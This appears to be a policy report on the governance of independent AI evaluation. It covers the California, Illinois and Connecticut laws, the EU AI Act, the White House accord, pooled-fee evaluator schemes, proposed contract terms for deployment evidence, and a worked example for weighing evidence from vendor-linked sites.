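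The ban's effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the complaints that customers would otherwise have kept to themselves. The University of Michigan researchers published their criticism of Epic's sepsis model, but there is no evidence that Epic would have tried to stop them without the ban. The ban also covers only certified health software. Another US law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, voids terms that forbid customers to post honest reviews, but only in standard contracts that the customer had no real chance to negotiate. A school district that negotiates an AI contract could still agree to a gag clause.

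### Who must evaluate AI, and who chooses the evaluator

The table compares six sets of AI rules as they stood in early December 2026. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an outside body that the state licenses or approves to check AI systems against set safety criteria.

| Rules | Who must undergo evaluation | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who publishes the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
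| California SB 813 | Nobody | The company, if it wants an evaluation | No duty to publish |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | The client | The auditor reports to the client |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, after redactions |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | The company chooses whether to take part; the law is silent on payment | IVOs report to the state |
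| EU AI Act, monitoring after sale | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider monitors its own system | Serious incidents go to the authorities |
| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | Each company | Not covered by the published deadlines |

Most of these rules either regulate who may call themselves an evaluator or forbid the crudest kind of payment. None gives an outside body the job of assigning the evaluator.

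### California

California's governor signed both of the state's bills on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set out how organisations can qualify as IVOs. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the state its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any system.

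Companies do not have to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the system passed an audit against a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. Companies may see that as a reason to get an audit, and also to look for an auditor likely to pass them.

California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the group Fathom as the bill's source. The analysis covers an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a state commission. Fathom also ran the poll, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, in which 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Fathom had an interest in that result, though the poll may still be sound.

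The companion law regulates auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register to sell covered AI audits from January 2029, and the public will be able to report misconduct. Auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial or other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating soon afterwards.

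### Illinois

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the only one of the three to require independent audits. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

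The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* restricts financial ties between developers and auditors more strictly than it restricts the developer's choice of auditor. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic would count. An auditor's hope of being hired again the next year presumably would not, because the Act provides for the developer to pay an auditor every year.

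The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe in general terms what it removed and why. The developer therefore cannot legally suppress a report for having unfavourable findings, which is a large improvement on a contract that lets it veto publication.

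The state, however, may see no more than the public does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the developer gives the state "the audit report", but the Act requires only a redacted copy. Another clause keeps secret any unredacted reports the state holds, which suggests that lawmakers expected the state to obtain some, but the Act does not specify how.

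The audit is also narrow, covering only whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The audit would probably not cover harm from a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time. According to The X Radio, the state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

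### Connecticut

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs from October 2027, in a pilot that ends in March 2031. Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure that risk. An approved IVO must reassess an AI model after a material change, including a change in how people use it.

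A company whose model passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage, but only for the harms the IVO checked for. It cannot use the result against the state's attorney general. It also loses the benefit if it misled the IVO or acted recklessly.

The company can pick any approved IVO, and the five may have different standards. If a vendor went to all five and showed only the highest score, the exaggeration in the earlier example of honest testers would grow from about 4 points to nearly 6. However, the state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified later causes the harm it was checked for, and a serious weakness in the IVO's methods was the cause. This gives IVOs a reason not to be too lenient, though only for failures that are discovered.

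The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That may be long enough to show whether companies want to take part, but probably not whether verified systems are safer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals most directly with evidence from real use. A provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Cooley compares these duties with the Illinois audits, since both require companies to document that their safety measures work. But the EU provider does its own monitoring, so it controls the data and interprets them first. Outsiders do not get the exposure data they would need to calculate a failure rate.

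Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

As Kalkar and colleagues note, the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to share information about their models with companies that build on them, while protecting trade secrets. Otherwise, a hospital software firm would have to assess its product knowing little about the model inside it.

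### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It asks companies to set their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, adds that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their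 compliance by that January date.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors' work has no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise even if the auditor never finished a report. The companies also choose the auditors, and no deadline covers publication. The accord may still lead to useful audits, and it will take effect a year before the Illinois law, but outsiders will be able to check only that a company hired an auditor.

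### Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues argue that rules like these leave in place the incentive that corrupted credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to a rival agency if they did not get the top rating. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

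Their alternative would keep the companies paying but take away their choice of evaluator:

1. A law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems need.
2. An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified for which kinds of work. An evaluator approved for classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking tools.
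3. Qualified evaluators would bid for each job with a written plan that names the system version, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A separately governed fund administrator would choose among the bids, looking at competence first and cost second. The company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement.
5. The administrator would pay as the evaluator completed each stage, without seeing the findings.

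Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block them. Evaluators would not be allowed to sell advice to the companies they assess, or be paid more for finding more faults. If a company withheld information, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence for a conclusion. Without that option, a company might do better by hiding its logs than by sharing them.

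The Gujarat trial only partly supports this proposal, because it combined a common fund with random assignment and pay for accuracy rather than competitive bidding.

The precedents are also only partial. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and which American companies have to fund, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. A closer precedent is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint an expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the regulator did not adopt it. Companies that benefit from choosing their evaluators will probably resist a similar plan for AI.

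### Who would see the results

Under the same proposal, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report. A developer and a customer would each get the findings about their own part of the system, without the other's secrets. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous statistics from many evaluations.

A company could dispute a finding, but any unresolved dispute would stay on the record. That would have prevented the kind of private editing that NCS4 allowed Evolv to do. But the public would see less detail than under the Illinois law, which requires the developer to publish the report itself, with redactions. A school might not learn from a short statement of the overall result that a weapons scanner misses knives. The school would benefit from the proposal only if it counted as a user entitled to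 the more detailed findings, or if the public statement had to list important failures.

### Accreditation and legal protection

In accreditation, an outside body confirms that evaluators are competent and checks that they remain so. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which sometimes slip test cases with known answers into an examiner's ordinary work. An AI evaluator could receive chat transcripts with 20 known failures inserted. This would measure the evaluator's skill without relying on the client's opinion. There are currently no criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators.

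Evaluators may also need legal protection. California's AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and the Illinois law protects some of the developers' own employees. These rules do little for a university researcher who tests a product uninvited. The company could close the researcher's account or sue for breach of its terms of use. In 2023, the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had used data from the site to criticise it. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but only after months of litigation.

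Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies should promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting dangerous flaws. This promise costs little and doesn't require a new agency. But it protects only research that outsiders can do with an ordinary account, and it doesn't give them incident logs. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms by letting approved researchers demand data that they show to be necessary and proportionate. The platform can offer other data instead, but it can't simply refuse.

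A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would make it harder for a developer to threaten an evaluator, but it would also leave people harmed by a careless evaluator with little recourse.

### Objections

Even a modest scheme costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the state's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, not including the audits themselves. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of it, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could drive out small firms and universities. A levy on AI companies would spread the cost better, though they might pass some of it on to customers. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the cost by requiring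 outside evaluation only where the harm could be serious and existing checks are too weak.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that AB 1405 was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors' quality. A register might therefore make bad auditors look official, according to a summary of the hearing on Citizen Portal. This worry is reasonable, since Gujarat's certified auditors filed false reports. But it is a better argument for introducing the rules in stages than for having none, because standards are unlikely to develop if nobody has to meet them.

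There are also too few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool overlaps heavily with the staff of the AI companies. The two groups often know each other socially and think about risk in similar ways, and a common fund would not change that. Strict rules on past and future employment would make evaluators more independent but leave even fewer of them. This shortage makes California's decision to drop the 12-month ban on taking a job with a client easier to understand, though the decision weakens the law.

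Developers worry about leaks, especially if they cannot choose who audits them. The Illinois law therefore lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. According to The X Radio, concerns raised by Anthropic and others led to amendments on protecting proprietary information. Such restrictions are sensible for model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because someone who stole the weights could run a copy of the model. But an auditor who cannot take notes on an incident log may be unable to support an unfavourable finding when the company disputes it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that evaluators who mishandle secrets lose their status.

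A company may also fear that an honest audit will be used against it. The law firm Cooley warns that reports could become evidence in lawsuits or point regulators to a company's weaknesses, and advises developers to consider what legal privilege can protect. Cooley sells such advice, but the risk is real and could lead companies to write less down, which would leave auditors with poorer evidence.

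Evaluation could also delay useful products, or arrive too late to matter. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If bidding, testing and the company's reply took three months, the results would often describe a model the developer had already replaced. An annual audit like Illinois's can check a company's procedures but could not test each of six models a year in depth. Evaluators could save time by agreeing access terms in advance and retesting only what had changed. Delay matters less for evidence from real use, because the product is already on the market and hospitals may keep an old version for years.

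The hardest objection is that the industry could gain influence over the body that assigns evaluators and so affect every report, whereas a developer that chooses its own evaluator can influence only the reports on its own products. California's SB 813 already requires the working groups that help develop the state's criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and rivals may keep one another honest, but the companies share an interest in lenient standards.

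Fees can also affect reviews in subtler ways. American drug companies have paid for much of the government's drug reviews since 1992, in return for deadlines on those reviews. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The Food and Drug Administration disputed their data. If Carpenter and colleagues were right, the terms of the funding changed how reviewers worked without companies having to influence any individual reviewer.

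Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance, giving members of the selection committee fixed terms and publishing an independent audit of the fund every year. They cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers. Its research and review committees work independently of its sponsors and of each other. A fund with some public money would be less dependent on the companies it oversees, but more exposed to a government that wanted to cut its budget or influence its findings.

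## Proposed contract terms and a way to weigh vendor-linked evidence

The law leaves most of the terms behind deployment evidence to the contracting parties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment, while only 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party (some allowed either). Buyers and evaluators can ask for better terms without waiting for legislators, and readers can ask better questions about claims that rest on contracts they cannot see. Nobody has tested the terms and questions proposed below as a package, although some of the terms already appear in real agreements.

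### Existing standards and a model contract

The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. The forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's main provisions. Adan and colleagues write that AEF-1 covers whether evaluators had enough access, computing power and time, controlled their own analysis, and were open about their methods.

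SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard, which it helped write. It takes money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses the funding in its public reports. Companies see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

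Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves and benefit if the public regards them as independent. The rules also cover only one evaluation at a time, so they would not stop a vendor from shopping among evaluators. As Adan and colleagues point out, AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access, which many outsiders lack.

For studies of a product in use, a better model is an agreement between a university and pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) includes the full text. Pymetrics gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million job applications. They could publish their results after giving the company 30 days to review the text. The company could remove only confidential information that it had supplied in writing and clearly marked, and it could ask for up to 30 more days to file a patent. If the findings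 were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper describe its efforts.

The findings were negative. US guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The company's own researchers had pooled all the applications and found no gap that large. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, in which the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. But when they analysed each job separately, Black applicants faced a statistically significant gap beyond the threshold in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data.

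The agreement had weaknesses too. Either side could end it with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. Pymetrics could therefore have cut short a study that was going badly. The researchers also had to delete the data within a day of the agreement ending, which makes their work hard to recheck. They worry that their results may discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily.

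### Terms for each arrangement

| Arrangement | Proposed terms | Routes blocked | Main cost | How a vendor could evade them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor contract | Customers may report safety problems to anyone and get their own logs and usage counts. No reward depends on favourable findings. | Control of data, power over publication | Work to protect personal data, and some unfair complaints | Supply logs without usage counts, or reward friendly customers at renewal |
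| Partner study | The vendor registers every pilot at its start, fixes the outcomes in advance and publishes whatever the result. | Choice of sites, choice of measures, power over publication | Rivals learn about the vendor's customers and plans | Call a pilot a "demonstration", or stop it early |
| Early access | The company may review a report only for named secrets, by a deadline. Redactions are visible, and the company has no veto over conclusions. | Power over publication, presentation | Leaks, and companies that refuse access altogether | Label bad news a trade secret, or drop the evaluator next time |
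| Endorsement | The endorser discloses payment, free access and the vendor's approval rights. The vendor does not use the endorsement as safety evidence. | Presentation | Less persuasive advertising | Place the endorsement next to a safety claim |

### Vendor contracts

The right to speak is much less useful without exposure data, so the contract should list what the vendor must hand over, including the number of uses, the software version, every alert or error, and whether staff overrode the system. If an attacker could exploit a security flaw, it is reasonable to make the customer wait perhaps 30 days before disclosing it publicly, as long as the customer can tell regulators immediately.

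Customers should also be free to publish their own tests. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested the same AI model on different providers' servers. The model scored 26 with one provider and 62 with another. A later check found that the lower-scoring provider rejected requests with more than four images, although the test allowed for 13. The researchers withheld the name of a third provider because its terms prohibit benchmarking, so buyers cannot use that result to choose a provider.

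Rewards are the hardest part to police. A contract can forbid a discount for a favourable case study, but a vendor can still offer a friendly customer a better price at renewal, and outsiders will struggle to prove why. If the contract states the price separately from any publicity work, an auditor can at least compare the renewal price with the original.

### Partner studies

A register can help even if a vendor leaves some pilots out, as long as the vendor may cite only pilots it registered before they began. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example runs three pilots but registers only one. It must choose that one before it knows the results, so a pass still justifies 64 per cent confidence that the system is safe, compared with only 53 per cent if the vendor could pick a passing pilot afterwards. The vendor could still register the site it expects to do best, so each entry should state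 who chose the site and how.

The entry should also give the software version, the planned number of uses, the end date and at least one measure of harm. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, includes pre-registration, partly so that readers can see whether researchers revised their goals because of the analysis. If a pilot stops early, its entry should remain on the register with an explanation.

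The publication clause could copy the 30-day review from the pymetrics agreement, but neither side should be able to withdraw data the researchers already have. The register could protect a vendor's sales plans by describing a site as "a 400-bed public hospital" and withholding its name until the pilot ends. A vendor may also fear that an early failure will damage its product's reputation long after it has fixed the fault. Letting the vendor describe its repairs alongside the findings, as pymetrics was allowed to, would reduce that damage.

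### Early access

Charnock and colleagues recommend similar terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The evaluator would decide the final text, and the company would have a limited time to correct factual errors and a narrow right to redact. They note that OpenAI had much broader rights over METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. A better clause would list in advance the kinds of secrets the company may redact, and would let the evaluator publish if the company did not reply by the deadline.

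Many companies may refuse such terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use third-party assessment "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise called an exit clause, which lets the company block the findings but not conceal the evaluation's existence, purpose or dates. This is much better than a secret veto. If a company used the clause only to hide failures, a blocked report would be as informative as a published failure, and in the earlier pilot example would lower the reader's belief that the system is safe from 50 to 17 per cent. But a company might also block a report to protect real secrets, so readers could not be as sure that a blocked report meant a failure.

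An agreement that covers the next two or three models would make it harder for a company to punish criticism by choosing another evaluator. However, evaluators do not always lose access after criticizing a company. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February 2026 that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, and Anthropic has since given METR wider access.

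A common fund for evaluation would also protect evaluators, but how well depends on its design. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial capital, which would give the industry a role in setting up the fund.

### Endorsements

The disclosure should appear in the endorsement itself and say whether the vendor could approve the wording. A viewer who learns only that a doctor received a free subscription may not realise that the vendor could also delete the doctor's complaints.

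Keeping endorsements out of safety arguments has a drawback, because sincere testimony can reveal something that statistics miss, as in the Penda clinician's account of the infant with a heart defect. Under the proposed terms, a vendor could still publish her story but would have to cite a study when claiming that the tool is safe. A vendor could evade this requirement by advertising that "500 hospitals trust us", which suggests safety without claiming it. Buyers can then ask what those hospitals measured.

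### Six questions about a deployment claim

Most readers have no contract to negotiate, but they can ask these questions about any claim based on real use:

1. Who paid? Payment includes free products, discounts and other business between the parties. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn about firms that rank AI models while also selling training data to their developers. They simulated two such firms, using a different AI model as the judge for each. One judge preferred the system trained on its own answers 61 per cent of the time, while the other judge preferred that system only 49 per cent of the time. Real firms may behave differently, but the simulation suggests that a judge can favour a client without any intent to cheat.
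2. Who chose the sites, and when? Choosing them after seeing the results leaves the most room for exaggeration.
3. How many deployments exist? The vendor's own advertising may give the number of customers, which the reader can compare with the number of sites in the study.
4. Who held the data? It is a good sign if someone other than the vendor could count both incidents and uses. Results for each site are better than an average, which hid the problem in the pymetrics data.
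5. Who could stop publication? If the people at the sites needed permission to speak, the absence of complaints is weak evidence.
6. Has anyone independent repeated the result? The repeat should use the same version in a similar setting, since Stenstrom and colleagues got very different scores from one model on two services. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to specify the contexts to which their results apply.

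The questions cover the motive for distortion, then the opportunities for it, and finally whether anyone has independently repeated the result. A reader short of time can start with the last question, because a good independent repeat makes the other answers less important. If nobody has repeated the result, the second and third questions help the reader judge how wrong the claim could be.

### A worked example: six silent sites

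Suppose 12 sites use a system equally often. The vendor reports that incidents at six of them fell from 1.0 to 0.5 per 1,000 uses but gives no figures for the other six. If the other six also started at 1.0 but now average 1.5, the overall rate is (6 × 0.5 + 6 × 1.5) / 12 = 1.0. The overall rate has not improved, although the vendor's report is accurate.

The tipping point, 1.5, is the average at the unreported sites that would cancel the reported benefit. It depends heavily on how many sites are unreported. The table keeps the six reported sites the same and changes only the total number of sites.

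| Total sites | Silent sites | Tipping point (incidents per 1,000 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 18 | 1.17 |
| 60 | 54 | 1.06 |

With eight sites, the rate at the two silent ones would have to rise to two and a half times its starting level. With 60 sites, a rise of about 6 per cent at the silent ones would be enough. These figures assume that every site started at 1.0. If the six silent sites in the original example had started at 1.5, an average of 1.5 now would mean their rate had not changed, and the overall rate would have fallen from 1.25 to 1.0.

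A buyer can also calculate a tipping point for the decision to buy. If the system must cut incidents by at least 20 per cent to be worth its price, it falls short once the six silent sites average more than 1.1.

### Judging whether the tipping point is plausible

Whether the silent sites could really average 1.5 depends first on how many uses each site had. With only 2,000 uses per site, we would expect about two incidents at each if the system made no difference, but the counts would vary a lot by chance. If the vendor picked the best six sites afterwards, they would typically average about one incident each, or 0.5 per 1,000 uses, and the other six would average about 1.5. Chance and selection alone could produce the whole result. With 100,000 uses per site, the best six would average about 0.93, so chance could not explain a fall to 0.5.

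If the sites are large, the differences among the six reported rates are informative. Suppose the system made no difference overall, but sites varied enough for the best six to average 0.5 and the rest 1.5. If the rates followed a bell curve, the best six would typically range from almost zero to about 0.9. If the reported rates all fall between 0.4 and 0.6, this explanation is much less likely, though it could still be right if the unreported sites differ in some important way, such as having no staff to check the system's output.

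The reason for the silence also matters. Six sites are less worrying if the vendor named them before the pilots began, or if they finished first, than if the vendor chose them after seeing all the results. A reader can ask whether any silent site stopped using the system and contact some of them directly. If three silent sites averaged 0.6, the other three would have to average 2.4 to cancel the benefit.

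Experience with similar products helps too. In the insurance institute's figures for Waymo, crashes fell more than twice as much in Phoenix as in San Francisco, so large differences between places are realistic. But the crash rate fell in both cities, whereas the tipping point here requires incidents to rise by half at the silent sites.

If the answer is still unclear, the buyer can run its own pilot. When the starting rate is known to be 1.0 per 1,000 uses, a pilot of about 20,000 uses would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 0.5.

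### Why a fixed discount would be wrong

A simpler approach would be to halve every benefit that a sponsored study reports. This would take no time and would stop buyers from making excuses for a product they already want. It would also spare them from deciding how much to discount each case, which the experiments on disclosure suggest people do poorly.

However, the right discount varies too much between cases for a fixed one to work. If the vendor in the example had reported on all 12 sites and incidents had halved across them, cutting the benefit to 25 per cent would understate it, because no sites were left out. If the six unreported sites average 1.5 times the baseline rate, 25 per cent is still too high, because the true benefit is zero. Similarly, Epic's figures held up much better for the second version of its sepsis model than for the first.

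A fixed discount would also remove much of the reward for better evidence, because the results of a vendor that registered its pilots and gave up its veto would be discounted as much as those of a vendor that did neither. The second vendor could also exaggerate to offset the discount, as advisers in the coin-jar experiment may have done. If buyers halve every figure, a vendor that reports a 60 per cent benefit when the true figure is 30 gets credit for 30, while an honest rival with the same product gets credit for 15.

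Some safety claims cannot be discounted this way. For example, if a vendor reports no serious incidents, halving the count still gives zero. The three-divided-by-*n* rule, with an allowance for unreported incidents, is more useful here.

A better response to missing answers is to widen the range of possible results. If a reader thinks the six sites that did not answer could average anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the system may have halved incidents or made no difference. That range may be acceptable for a tool that sorts office e-mail, but a hospital considering a tool that advises on drug doses should ask for the missing results or test the tool on its own cases before relying on it.
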